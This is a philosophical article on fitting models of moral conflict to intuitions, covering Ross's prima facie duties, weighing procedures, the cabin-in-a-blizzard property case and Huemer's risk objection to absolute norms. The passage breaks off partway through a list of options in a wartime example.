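# Fitting models of moral conflict to intuitions: absolute norms, relative weights and the risk of fitting after the fact

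## What is a model of moral conflict, and what can be adjusted in it?

A hiker in the high mountains is caught in a life-threatening blizzard and finds a stranger's cabin, locked and empty for the winter. She breaks a window, climbs in and stays three days, until the weather clears. She eats the owner's food and burns his furniture in the fireplace to stay alive.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, told this story to make a point about property rights, and thought it obvious that the hiker is justified. Philosophers disagree about why she is, and about what happened to the owner's right. But most would agree that a general requirement to leave other people's belongings alone conflicts here with a general requirement to preserve life. A model of moral conflict is an explicit procedure for settling cases like this one. It takes a description of the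 case and gives a judgement on each thing the person could do.

A *norm* is a general moral requirement or prohibition, such as "do not take what belongs to others". An *absolute norm* is one that no competing consideration can override. A *pro tanto norm* always counts, but other norms can outweigh it, and its *weight* is how much it counts against them. A *verdict*, which can come from a person or a model, classifies an act in a given case as required, permitted or forbidden. An *intuition* is a verdict that seems right when someone considers the case, without inference from a theory. *Calibration* means choosing a model's absolute norms, weights and other settings so that its verdicts match a set of intuitions.

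### Ross's prima facie duties

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of norms that matter but can be overridden in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he argued against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, may not be broken to relieve distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so every apparent conflict of duties is really a question of which act would produce the most good.

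Ross tested Kant's and Moore's theories against cases. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, ought to break the promise, which is evidence against Kant's theory. Now suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. Moore's theory implies that the promise should be broken for the one extra unit. Ross thought that nobody really believes this, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

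Ross's own account rests on what he called a *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. Later philosophers often say "pro tanto" instead. He compared such duties to forces in physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. An outweighed duty also doesn't disappear. Ross observed that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and still has a duty to make it up to the other person.

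Ross first listed seven types of duty: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He then argued that justice and self-improvement belong under the general duty to produce good, which leaves the five that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) attributes to him. The duty not to harm people is generally weightier than the duty to do them good, and promises, reparation and gratitude also usually outweigh beneficence unless a great deal is at stake. Ross offered no ranking beyond these tendencies. He held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he saw no general rules for estimating that balance and borrowed Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. On his view, we can be certain of the general duties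 but never of what to do in a particular case, much as we can list a poem's merits and faults but can't deduce from them how beautiful it is.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, John Rawls objected that a plurality of principles with no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception". Ross already had a reply: Moore also recognised several kinds of good, including knowledge and pleasure, and when those compete he too can only fall back on an opinion about which is greater. The reply is fair, but it shows only that Moore's theory has the same gap.

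### Filtering, then weighing

A model-builder fills the gap with explicit settings. The simplest model that can represent both Kant's exceptionless duties and Ross's defeasible ones has four steps.

1. List the options open to the person and, for each, the norms that count for it or against it.
2. Discard every option that breaches an absolute norm.
3. For each remaining option, add up the weights of the norms in its favour and subtract the weights of the norms against it.
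4. Compare the totals. If one option has the highest total, it is required. If several tie for highest, each is permitted. All other options, including those already discarded, are forbidden.

The last two steps follow a formal model by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They write of *reasons*, meaning facts that speak for or against an act, where Ross wrote of duties, and they restate his theory in those terms. The total for an option *o* is

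M(*o*) = (sum of weights for *o*) − (sum of weights against *o*).

The hiker can break in or stay outside, and the relevant norms are "do not take or destroy what belongs to others" and "preserve life". Suppose first that the property norm is absolute. Breaking in breaches it, so step 2 removes that option, and the model implies that the hiker must stay outside and very probably freeze. This result is the same whether the weight of her life is 100 or a billion, because the calculation never uses it.

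If the property norm is instead pro tanto, with a weight of 5, and the preservation of life has a weight of 100, step 2 removes nothing. Breaking in scores 100 − 5 = 95. Staying outside scores 0, since no norm counts in its favour (counting her death against it as well would only widen the gap). The verdict is now that she must break in. The facts of the case are the same in both runs, and the verdict reversed only because the builder changed the property norm's type.

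Whether an act is permitted depends on how its total compares with the totals of the other available options, so adding an option can change the verdict. If there were an unlocked public shelter a hundred metres from the cabin, walking there would preserve her life without destroying anyone's furniture, so it would score 100. Breaking in would still score 95, but it would now be forbidden.

The filter can also rule out every option. This happens in the original case if the builder makes both norms absolute and counts letting oneself freeze as a breach of the norm to preserve life. Every option then breaches a norm, and step 2 leaves nothing to weigh. Feinberg similarly argued that if one person's right to life is absolute, and only taking another's property can save that life, the right to property cannot also be absolute.

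### The settings

A builder has to choose which norms to include before deciding anything else, such as which to make absolute. Even Ross's short list is open to revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Phillips, a sympathetic reader of Ross, would drop the separate duty not to harm and treat harming as an especially bad kind of outcome. Moore's followers would reduce the whole list to a single norm. In the cabin case, a model without the property norm would still yield the verdict that the hiker must break in, but it would no longer show that the owner had lost something that mattered morally.

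The weights are the most visible setting, but they have the least authority behind them. Ross used numbers in his promise example, but only as a supposition. He held that goodness comes in definite amounts but denied that anyone could measure them with confidence. Assigning fixed weights to whole types of norm goes further than he was willing to go, because he left the balance to judgement in each case. A model builder can follow him and set the weights afresh each time, but then the model can return whatever verdict the builder already had in mind.

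A *threshold* is the amount of good at stake above which a norm no longer forbids an act. A milder version of the blizzard shows how it differs from a weight. Suppose the hiker faces only a cold and miserable night, and avoiding it is worth 20. If the property norm has a weight of 5 and no threshold, she must break in, since 20 exceeds 5. If the norm has a threshold of 50, it works as a filter below that amount, and she must put up with the cold. In the original case 100 units are at stake, so she must break in under either setting.

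The rule for combining weights can also be adjusted. Adding them up assumes that a norm has the same weight in every situation, which is often false. Alcaraz and colleagues therefore allow for facts that are not themselves reasons but change the weight of a reason. An *undercutter* cancels it, an *attenuator* reduces it and an *amplifier* increases it. In their example, you can eat a piece of cake, as you promised your mother, or give it to your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier that day. The reasons for eating it are the promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2). The reasons for giving it to your niece are her hunger (3) and her pleasure (2), but the theft counts against it (3) because cake would reward stealing. Eating scores 4 and giving scores 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels its weight, and your niece turns out to be sincerely sorry, which reduces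 the weight of the theft to 1. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 4, so the verdict changes even though the basic weights stay the same.

The rule for how much an attenuator reduces a weight can also be adjusted, and Alcaraz and colleagues define four. One subtracts the attenuator's weight, so a regret of weight 2 takes the theft from 3 to 1. The other three in effect divide by one plus the regret, which also gives 1, so all four agree in their example. But if the theft has a weight of 5, subtraction leaves 3 and division leaves about 1.7. Eating and giving then tie at 2 under subtraction, so you may do either, while under the other rules you must give the cake away. Alcaraz and colleagues found in simulations that the choice of rule made only a modest difference to accuracy over many cases, but it can change the verdict in a single case, as here.

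Step 4 rests on a deeper assumption. Feinberg's intuition was that the hiker may justifiably break in, but the model's verdict was that she must. With a single scale, an act is permitted but not required only when the totals tie exactly, and it would be odd if moral permission always depended on such a coincidence. Tucker (2022), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, traces this problem to the assumption that a reason can push an act towards being permissible only to the extent that it pushes the alternative towards being impermissible. *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment* reports that his later book separates these two effects by giving each reason a *justifying* weight and a *requiring* weight.

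In the cabin case, the hiker's survival might have a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of only 3, while the property norm has a weight of 5 for both. She may break in because survival's justifying weight of 100 exceeds the property norm's requiring weight of 5. She may also stay outside out of scruple, because the property norm's justifying weight of 5 exceeds survival's requiring weight of 3. This matches the intuition better, but it also doubles the number of weights the builder can choose.

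### Describing judgements and saying what is right

The same steps and settings can serve two purposes. A *descriptive* model describes how people judge, so its verdict "permitted" is a prediction that some group of people will call the act permitted. In a *normative* model, the same verdict is a claim that the hiker really may do it.

Matching intuitions means something different for descriptive and normative models. Suppose 90 out of 100 people say that the hiker may burn the furniture. A descriptive model of that group that gives the verdict "forbidden" has failed, whether or not the people are right, because it was meant to predict their answers. For a normative model, the 90 answers are at best evidence. The respondents may have overlooked something or share a prejudice, and then the model's verdict could be correct even though it differs from theirs.

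Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, describes the normative kind of model, which takes descriptive facts about a case and predicts the moral facts. On this account, a moral model differs from a moral law because it does not make acts right or wrong, just as a weather model does not make it rain. Builders fit the model to pairs of inputs and outputs, for example the facts about a doctor who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five, paired with the verdict that the doctor may not. Powers acknowledges that the comparison with weather is limited, because a forecaster can check a prediction by looking at the sky, while someone who predicts that the hiker may burn the chairs has to use an intuition in place of an observation.

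Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. He allowed that some convictions are illusory, but thought we should reject them only when they conflict with others that survive reflection better. A mismatch between a model and an intuition can therefore be evidence against either. Many philosophers think the proper method of ethics is to adjust each in light of the other, which is known as reflective equilibrium.

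It also matters whose convictions they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross sometimes appeals to the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people and sometimes to those of the "plain man", and that the two may disagree. A descriptive model can take either group as its population without being mistaken, but choosing a group for a normative model is a substantive claim about who is better at seeing what is right.

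Neither sort of model has to describe how a person deliberates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* explains, accounts of weighing reasons concern the structure of morality itself. The hiker with frozen fingers doesn't add anything up before she breaks the window, but that is not a flaw in a normative model that permits her to break it.

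## May someone take another's property to save a life?

Almost everyone agrees that the hiker may break into the cabin, but even a model with no property norm would permit that. Judgments about what she should do and feel afterward are better evidence of what a model should contain. Feinberg thought it natural for her to thank the owner and regret the damage, and thought nearly everyone would agree that she owes compensation for the food, the window and the furniture. She owes it for the same reason that people must repay debts and return what they borrow. Feinberg argued that if she had infringed none of the owner's rights, the owner might merit sympathy or charity, but she could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

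A model of the cabin case therefore has to explain both the permission and the debt, and it could get the permission right without accounting for the debt.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, lays out the case as a logical puzzle. Slightly compressed, it consists of three claims:

1. The owner has a right that nobody use the cabin without his permission.
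2. If he has that right, everyone else has a duty to keep out, and anyone who breaches the duty acts wrongly.
3. The hiker does not act wrongly.

All three claims look true, but the first two together imply that the third is false. Shafer-Landau splits the second claim into two steps, from right to duty and from duty to wrongdoing, so that someone can accept the first step and reject the second.

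### Does the hiker do wrong after all?

One way out is to hold that property rights are absolute and give up the third claim, but few philosophers have done so. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick left open whether property rights may be suspended to avert "catastrophic moral horror", a question he hoped largely to avoid, as Thomson notes in *Some Ruminations on Rights*. Shafer-Landau slightly overstates Nozick's position when he says that Nozick allowed it.

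The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard looks like a better candidate. In a chapter reprinted as Mises Daily's *Lifeboat Situations*, he imagines a sinking ship with too many people for its eight-place lifeboat. For Rothbard, who gets a place depends first on who owns the boat. If the owner is alive, or left rules for such a crisis, the owner decides. If the owner died and left no rules, the boat counts as unowned, and the first eight people to reach it own their places. Anyone who throws one of them out is a "criminal aggressor", whom the victim may repel by force and prosecute later. By the same reasoning, the owner of the cabin could push the hiker back out into the snow if he were at home. If he were away, he could have her prosecuted when he got back, or pardon her.

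But Rothbard separates political ethics, which covers rights and the proper use of force, from personal morality, and says it isn't his concern whether a desperate person acts morally in seizing a place. He criticises fellow libertarians who argue that the property right must have lapsed because taking the place would be moral. So he keeps the first claim but doesn't rule on the third, and it is a misreading to cite him for the verdict that the hiker's act is "forbidden".

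Rothbard's account does leave the hiker with something to answer for, but it goes too far by treating her as an aggressor who is liable to punishment, not as a debtor who is in the clear once she pays. The owner's right to use force is even harder to accept. *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Christie, 2006) describes *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case from 1908. According to the complaint, a family caught in a sudden storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock, the dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The state's supreme court allowed their suit to go ahead. On Rothbard's principles, the servant was merely protecting his employer's property. The court's ruling doesn't settle the moral question, but it is very hard to side with the servant.

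Rothbard also objects to this kind of test. He thinks lifeboat cases are too abnormal for us to learn anything from them about an ethic for ordinary life. He compares them to the case of a parent who can save only one of two drowning children, from which nobody concludes that parents have no reason to save their children. He's right about the parent, but the principle survives that case because it never implied that parents can do the impossible. The hiker, by contrast, can respect the owner's property, even though it means freezing to death. An absolute right is supposed to hold in all circumstances, so a blizzard is a fair test of it.

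A case from Thomson counts against a softer version of this answer, that the hiker does wrong but has an excuse. A child will soon die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and nobody can contact you. Nobody blames the people who break open the box. If they acted wrongly, they would need an excuse to escape blame, such as panic, ignorance or provoked rage. But they may be calm, well informed and unrelated to the child, and a bystander who told them "You ought not go ahead" would be mistaken. Thomson's case is a better test than Feinberg's, because the hiker's fear for her own life might well excuse her.

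### Outweighing the owner's right

The second answer is that the owner has only a pro tanto right, which the hiker's need outweighs. Feinberg attributes a version of this answer to the philosopher William Frankena and explains it by distinguishing claims from rights. Claims vary in strength. The owner and the freezing hiker both have a claim to the firewood, but the hiker's is stronger, and only the stronger claim amounts to a right in the circumstances. The owner still has a claim, and anyone who overrides it has to show what outweighed it.

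If "right" in the first claim means a pro tanto right, the second claim is false, because a weightier consideration can override a pro tanto duty without anyone acting wrongly. If "right" means an actual right, the first claim is false while the storm lasts.

Feinberg thought this answer could not account for the debt, since the storm has overridden the only right the owner had. Phillip Montague, whose view Shafer-Landau reports, thought it could. He held that a pro tanto right still matters after it is outweighed, just as Ross thought a promise still matters when it is right to break it. That is why something still counts morally against the taking even though it is permissible.

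Montague seems to have the stronger position, but the weighing procedure alone doesn't produce his result. The hiker's total would still be 95 if the 5 were subtracted for a cut she got from the broken glass rather than for the owner's property. Yet she owes the owner something for his property, while she would owe nobody for the cut. To represent the debt, the model would have to record whose loss the 5 is and keep that information after the verdict.

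### Writing the emergency into the right

Shafer-Landau prefers specification. On this view, the owner's right to exclude people from the cabin always had an exception for certain emergencies, so the hiker did not go against it. Within its limits, the right is absolute. Specification replaces the first claim with a narrower one and keeps the other two.

Feinberg objected that nobody has ever written out such a right in full. He thought a complete statement of the right to life would fill a book, and that people who now agree the right exists would split into "a hundred quarreling sects" over the exceptions. Shafer-Landau accepts both points but thinks neither is a strong objection, because a right can exist before anyone knows its full content, and we can know that it has an exception for deadly blizzards without knowing all the others.

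Thomson has a deeper objection to saying that the hiker may break in because the owner's right doesn't cover emergencies. If we can only find out that the right doesn't cover emergencies by first deciding that people in emergencies may break in, then the right explains nothing. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she raises the same objection to the idea that a promise gives someone a claim only when the promisor ought to keep it. She says this gets the order backwards, because what we ought to do depends partly on what claims people have against us.

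Shafer-Landau replies that the exceptions might be few and general. Someone could then start from the right and its exceptions, add the facts of the blizzard and derive the permission, as with any other moral principle. He admits that a hard case may force a redraft, but says that every moral theorist revises principles in light of cases. He also points out that his rivals face the same problem, because they must decide when something outweighs a right, which is equivalent to deciding which exceptions it contains.

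The last point is correct, and it matters for anyone who fits models to verdicts. Shafer-Landau himself says that the specified, pro tanto and infringement accounts can all accommodate the same set of permissions, so no collection of "permitted" or "forbidden" verdicts could favour one over another.

His answer to the circularity charge is less convincing. It works if someone listed the right's few exceptions before meeting the case, but not if the right gains an exception each time an awkward case turns up. He offers no draft of the exceptions, so we can't check which kind of right he has.

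### Infringing a right without violating it

Feinberg's own answer relies on a distinction he borrowed from Thomson's lecture *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). To *infringe* a right is to make something happen that its holder has a right not to have happen. To *violate* a right is to infringe it wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it. The owner still had his right during the storm, which is why she owes him something afterwards.

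Shafer-Landau complains that defenders of this view never say which step of the puzzle they reject, but Feinberg did. He accepted that a right implies a duty, and concluded that a person may sometimes justifiably fail to do her duty. Shafer-Landau's real disagreement is about the word "duty", since he takes "X has a duty not to do A" to mean that X may not do A. If he is right, Feinberg needs a different word for what the hiker owed the owner before the storm passed, but the underlying idea stays the same.

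Thomson fills in the view with a variation on the drug case in which somebody reaches you by telephone and you refuse permission. She thinks that whether the rescuers may still break open the box depends on what it is worth to you. If snapping a toothpick on your desk would save a life, they may snap it even if you refuse. If they would have to burn the last photograph of your dead mother, Thomson thinks they may not, though she has considerable sympathy for people who disagree. She suggests that a right becomes more stringent the more its holder values the thing it protects. On that suggestion, the property norm can't have the same weight for all property. The hiker may burn the owner's chairs, but perhaps not if they are all the owner has left of his father.

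Feinberg and Thomson differ about how much the hiker has to pay. Feinberg's comparison with a debt suggests the full amount. Thomson says the rescuers must pay "some, if not all" of the cost, because the burden of saving the child should fall fairly on everyone. Suppose your box and drug cost $300 to replace and there are two rescuers. Each of you should end up $100 worse off, so the rescuers owe you $200 between them. For this reason Thomson prefers not to speak of compensation.

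### Does the debt prove that there was a right?

Feinberg and Thomson both argue that because the hiker owes the owner something, she must have infringed a right of his. Shafer-Landau objects that a driver who fills up at a petrol station owes its owner money, but has infringed no right of his by taking the petrol. He adds that if you run across a neighbour's lawn to save a drowning child, you have infringed the neighbour's right, on Thomson's view, and yet you surely owe him nothing.

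Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* defends Thomson against the petrol example. On Soriano's reading, the infringement view holds that every infringement calls for compensation. It doesn't imply that compensation is owed only for infringements, so the petrol station is no counterexample. This defence protects the view but undermines Feinberg's argument for it, which inferred an infringement from the debt to show that the owner's right had survived the storm. Feinberg's own comparison has the same weakness, since a borrower owes the lender a book without having infringed any right by borrowing it.

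The lawn case is less of a problem than it looks, because the neighbour has suffered no loss to compensate, and Soriano counts an apology as compensation anyway. If the rescuer flattened a bed of prize dahlias on the way, most people would expect an offer to replace them.

A specificationist can also write the debt into the right. The owner's right might be that nobody use the cabin without his permission, except to save a life and on condition of paying afterwards. Both conditions are needed, because if payment were enough, anyone could take over the cabin on a sunny weekend by leaving money on the table. The right then correctly implies that the hiker may use the cabin and must pay for it. But the only reason for adding the payment clause was that we already thought the hiker should pay, so Thomson's circularity objection applies again. The best argument for the infringement view is that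 it explains the debt with the same right that rules out weekend visitors, without adding a clause.

Shafer-Landau could also reply, as he does to Montague, that moral considerations left out of a right's specification still matter and can explain why taking the property involved a moral loss. He says these considerations work exactly like Montague's overridden rights. It is then hard to see what specification has gained, since the owner's interest in his cabin again counts as a pro tanto consideration.

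Thomson adds a further duty that any account must explain, the duty to seek a release in advance. A manufacturer contracts to supply 100 widgets to each of two companies, then finds that it can make only 100. Without the widgets, one company would lose $1,000 and the other $800. The manufacturer should warn both and try to buy a release from one. If there is no time for that, it should bear at least part of the loss of whichever company goes without. If only the company that gets the widgets had a claim, the manufacturer would have no reason to contact the other. Similarly, a hiker with a working satellite phone should presumably try to call the owner before she breaks in through the window.

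All this assumes that she owes him something, which Christie, a legal scholar, denies. He argues that nobody has to pay for property destroyed to save a life, as long as the people involved didn't create the danger. In *Mouse's Case* (England, 1609), a passenger on a Thames barge threw another passenger's goods overboard to keep the barge from sinking in a storm. The owner sued and lost, because in such a danger "everyone ought to bear his loss for the safeguard and life of a man". Philosophers usually cite *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) on the other side, where a ship's owners had to pay $500 for damage to the dock that held their ship through a storm. Christie observes that the crew were saving a ship and no lives were at stake. The *Restatements of Torts*, influential American summaries of the law, require payment even when a life is at stake, but he finds almost no precedent for this rule.

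Christie's cases weaken the claim that everyone agrees about the debt, but they don't quite match the cabin. The man who lost his goods in *Mouse's Case* was on the barge, so their loss helped to save him too. The cabin's owner was safe at home and gained nothing from the fire. It seems safer to take as the datum that the rescuers "must at least offer" to pay, as Thomson says, and to leave open how much the owner may accept.

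### The cabin and the violinist

Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) contains the best-known case against the idea that if a life outweighs property, it also outweighs other things that belong to us. The Society of Music Lovers kidnaps you and connects a famous violinist to your body so that your kidneys can clean his blood as well as yours. He will die if you disconnect him now, but he will recover if you stay connected for nine months. Thomson and many others think you may disconnect him.

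John Martin Fischer argued that anyone who accepts Feinberg's verdict that a stranger may use your cabin to stay alive should reconsider whether the violinist may use your kidneys. Simkulet (2016), in *Abortion, Property, and Liberty*, replies that the right to life trumps your right to property but not your right to liberty. The cases don't yet match, because the hiker is taking something, whereas you are deciding whether to withdraw something. The matching cabin case would be an owner who comes home on the second day of the storm and throws the hiker out, which seems wrong.

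Simkulet's distinction fits both verdicts, but it is less plausible as a fixed ranking, with liberty above life and life above property. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the famous violinist* mentions Thomson's variation in which the violinist needs you for only an hour, and it then looks wrong to let him die. Thomson also thought that the photograph of your mother could matter enough to you that burning it would be wrong, even to save a life. So the amount at stake matters as well as its kind. A model needs two extra settings to fit all four verdicts. It has to give bodily liberty more weight than most property, and it has to let the weight of each vary with the burden.

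### A new case

Suppose the hiker is warm enough in her tent but her dog is freezing, and only the stove in the cabin can save it. An absolute property norm forbids the break-in. A specified right with an exception for saving human life also forbids it, unless someone later extends the exception to dogs. On the pro tanto and infringement accounts, the verdict depends on how much weight the dog's life has against the property right. Thomson thinks that we may pinch a person without consent to spare a single cow excruciating pain, which suggests that saving the dog has some weight against breaking a window. If the hiker may go in, the infringement account also implies that she should ask permission first if possible and offer to pay afterwards. The table compares the four answers.

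| Answer | May the hiker break in? | Why would she owe the owner anything? | Predictions for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right is absolute and she does wrong | No. Rothbard keeps the right absolute but leaves the moral question open | She wronged him. Rothbard makes her liable to prosecution, which goes beyond a debt | Firm: no emergency makes a taking permissible |
| Her need outweighs a pro tanto right | Yes | His right still counts after losing, but the model must record whose loss it was | None until someone supplies the weights |
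| The right never covered emergencies | Yes | A payment clause in the right, or a consideration outside it | Firm if the exceptions are already written, otherwise none |
| She infringes the right without violating it | Yes | She acted against a right that he still had | The permission depends on the weights, but she should ask first and offer to make good any loss |

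## Which norms should a model treat as absolute?

Respect for property is a poor candidate for an absolute norm, because almost nobody thinks the hiker should freeze rather than break into a locked cabin. A better candidate is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's norm that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues against all absolute norms, but he uses Anscombe's as his main example because it is less controversial than most.

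One reason to treat a norm as absolute is that enough trivial benefits can outweigh any norm with a finite weight. Suppose a judge could entertain a television audience by sentencing a man she knows to be innocent. Give the norm against punishing the innocent a weight of 1,000, and each viewer's mild enjoyment a weight of 0.001. With a million viewers, the totals are equal, and with one more, sentencing him becomes morally required. Giving the norm a heavier weight only raises the number of viewers needed. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, expects most people to say that no amount of pleasure could make it right to kill an innocent person.

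A norm also seems not to protect anyone if a large enough gain can always outweigh it. The man's safety would then depend on how much others stood to gain from his punishment, which is what a right against unjust punishment is meant to prevent.

Both arguments are strongest when the gain is trivial. If the conviction would prevent a riot that would kill a thousand people, some people who would never trade the man's freedom for entertainment will hesitate. They can consistently hold that no amount of enjoyment could justify the conviction but that saving enough lives could. The norm would then take priority over enjoyment without being absolute. The argument from protection is also weaker here, since the riot's victims are innocent too and following the norm would let them die. Someone who accepts absolute norms has to say that the judge would wrong the man by convicting him but would not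 wrong the victims by refusing to.

### Three ways to make a norm absolute

A builder who decides that a norm is absolute still has to choose how to represent it. The *filter* from the cabin case removes options that violate the norm before any weighing starts. *Lexical priority* ranks the norm above all other considerations, which only break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Infinite weight* keeps the weighing procedure but scores each breach as minus infinity, so no finite gain can offset it.

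All three forbid the televised sentence, but they give different results when every option breaches the norm. Suppose a dictator forces the judge to sentence everyone on one of two lists of innocent people. The short list has one name and would bring 1,000 units of good. The long list has two names and would bring 2,000. A filter discards both options and gives no verdict. Lexical priority selects the short list because one breach is better than two, regardless of the units of good. With infinite weights, both options score minus infinity, so they tie and the judge may choose either. They would still tie if the long list had a billion names. Barrington likewise objects that infinite weights make killing one person exactly as bad as killing billions.

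### When no option is left

Unlike the judge's predicament, the widget manufacturer's is not contrived. The manufacturer has two contracts and only enough widgets to fulfil one. If the norm against breaking contracts is absolute, the filter discards every delivery plan, because each plan breaks a contract. So a single absolute norm is enough to produce a conflict. Barrington, whose own theory uses a filter, concedes that the theory still needs either a separate procedure for such cases or an explanation of why they can't arise.

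Making only prohibitions absolute would partly explain why absolute norms can't conflict. Requirements to help can conflict because a person can't be in two places at once, whereas someone who sits still can obey prohibitions on killing, lying and stealing all at once. But a norm's wording doesn't show which kind it is. "Do not break contracts" is worded as a prohibition, yet a manufacturer can't fulfil a contract to deliver goods by sitting still. Only norms that people can obey by refraining from action should be absolute, and even those can become impossible to obey for someone who has already acted. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill, for example, may be unable to avoid running somebody over, whether she steers left, steers right or lets go of the wheel.

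The restriction also leads to verdicts that many people reject. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. If the norm against lying is absolute and the norm to protect your friend is not, Kant's verdict follows, and the model has no conflict to resolve. You may keep silent, but you may not lie, even if silence would give your friend away. The builder has made the model consistent by deciding in advance that helping people never matters enough to justify breaking an absolute norm.

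Another way out is to limit absolute norms to intended harm. On an absolutist version of the *doctrine of double effect*, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but a great enough good can justify harm that someone merely foresees. A pilot may never bomb civilians to frighten their country into surrender, but he may bomb a military target even though he expects some civilians nearby to die. This limit helps with the driver's case, because she doesn't intend to hit anyone whichever way she steers and so all her options reach the weighing stage, but it doesn't help with the case of the judge with the two lists, because she intentionally sentences people whichever list she picks.

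A builder can also rank the absolute norms, so that a higher one can override a lower one but ordinary gains and losses can't override any of them. Barrington suggests that this would have helped Kant. If the norm against abetting murderers ranks above the norm against lying, you may lie to save your friend but not for any amount of money. But then only the top norm is fully absolute, because a higher norm can override each of the others. Ranking also doesn't help the manufacturer, whose two contracts fall under the same norm.

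Finally, a model could represent the conflict without resolving it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who keeps separate totals for the two sides of a choice. The model classifies her as conflicted if both totals are high and close together, as they might be in a choice between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, and as indifferent if both are low. Classifying her as conflicted may describe her state of mind accurately, but it doesn't help her decide whom to save.

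### Huemer's argument from risk

People often don't know which acts would breach a norm, though every case so far assumes that they do. Huemer asks what an absolute norm implies about an act that has a probability *p* of breaching it. The norm might forbid the act whenever *p* is above 0, only when *p* is 1, or whenever *p* exceeds some cut-off in between. He argues that all three answers are bad.

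If absolute norms forbid any risk of a violation, courts can never convict anyone, since no evidence completely excludes innocence. Ordinary activity has to stop as well, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, pictured such people "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Barrington imagines that Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill, wants to drive to work in a well-maintained car with a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. A filter that allows no risk forbids the drive, and probably forbids staying at home too, since Gary might leave the gas on and blow up his neighbours. Infinite weights cannot separate the options, because driving, staying at home and racing drunk through the town centre all score minus infinity. Lexical priority can separate them, but it requires Gary to choose whichever is least likely to kill, however small the difference and however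 much he loses by it, so he has to stay at home even if he starves.

If an absolute norm applies only when a breach is certain, it almost never applies. It would allow a judge who was 99.9% sure of a defendant's innocence to convict him for the sake of a large enough television audience.

A cut-off avoids both results. Suppose a court may convict, if enough good would come of it, only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 1%. Two unrelated defendants come to trial, each with a 0.9% chance of being innocent. The court may convict either one, whatever it decides about the other. But if it convicts both, the chance that it punishes at least one innocent person is

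1 − 0.991² ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8%, which is over the limit. Each conviction is permissible regardless of the other, yet the pair is forbidden. Huemer calls the principle that this breaks "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". He restricts the principle to acts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't apply to a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but will set off by cutting both.

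A stricter standard of proof only postpones the problem. Suppose the court convicted only defendants whose chance of innocence was 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the 1% limit. The chance that it had punished at least one innocent person would still pass 1% after about a thousand convictions, and would exceed 99.99% after a million.

Huemer concludes that we should do without absolute norms. If a breach that is certain has weight *W*, a breach with probability *p* can have weight *p* × *W*. If *W* is a million, each of the two convictions has a moral weight of 9,000 and the pair has a weight of 18,000, so no anomaly arises when the court considers them together.

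This works less well for someone who wants *W* to be enormous. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, supposes that some kind of act is wrong even to save a million lives, so a breach must count for more than a million deaths. A 1% chance of a breach then counts for more than 10,000 deaths. If an act would save 10,000 people and was 99% likely to be permissible, the 1% chance of a breach would still make it wrong. Pruss finds this very implausible, and it is hard to disagree. He guesses that someone who knowingly breaches such a norm sets her will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life, while someone who takes a small risk of a breach does not. If he is right, a 1% chance of a breach isn't morally equivalent to a hundredth of a breach, and absolutists have a reason to want a cut-off after all.

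### Can a cut-off work?

One reply is to apply the cut-off to all of a person's acts taken together, so that convicting one defendant can make it wrong to convict the next. Huemer attributes a view roughly like this to Patrick Hawley, and asks whose earlier acts count. If everyone's acts count, each conviction anywhere leaves less of the limit for later ones, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty. If only one's own acts count, different juries need different standards. With a limit of 5%, a new jury would have to be 95% sure of guilt, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be about 99% sure.

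Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose a limit on the risk to each individual. A criminal justice system is practically certain to punish some innocent people, but it may give any particular person only a tiny chance of wrongful punishment. Huemer answers with a case in which the limit is 10% per person. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end it in three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took.

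- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
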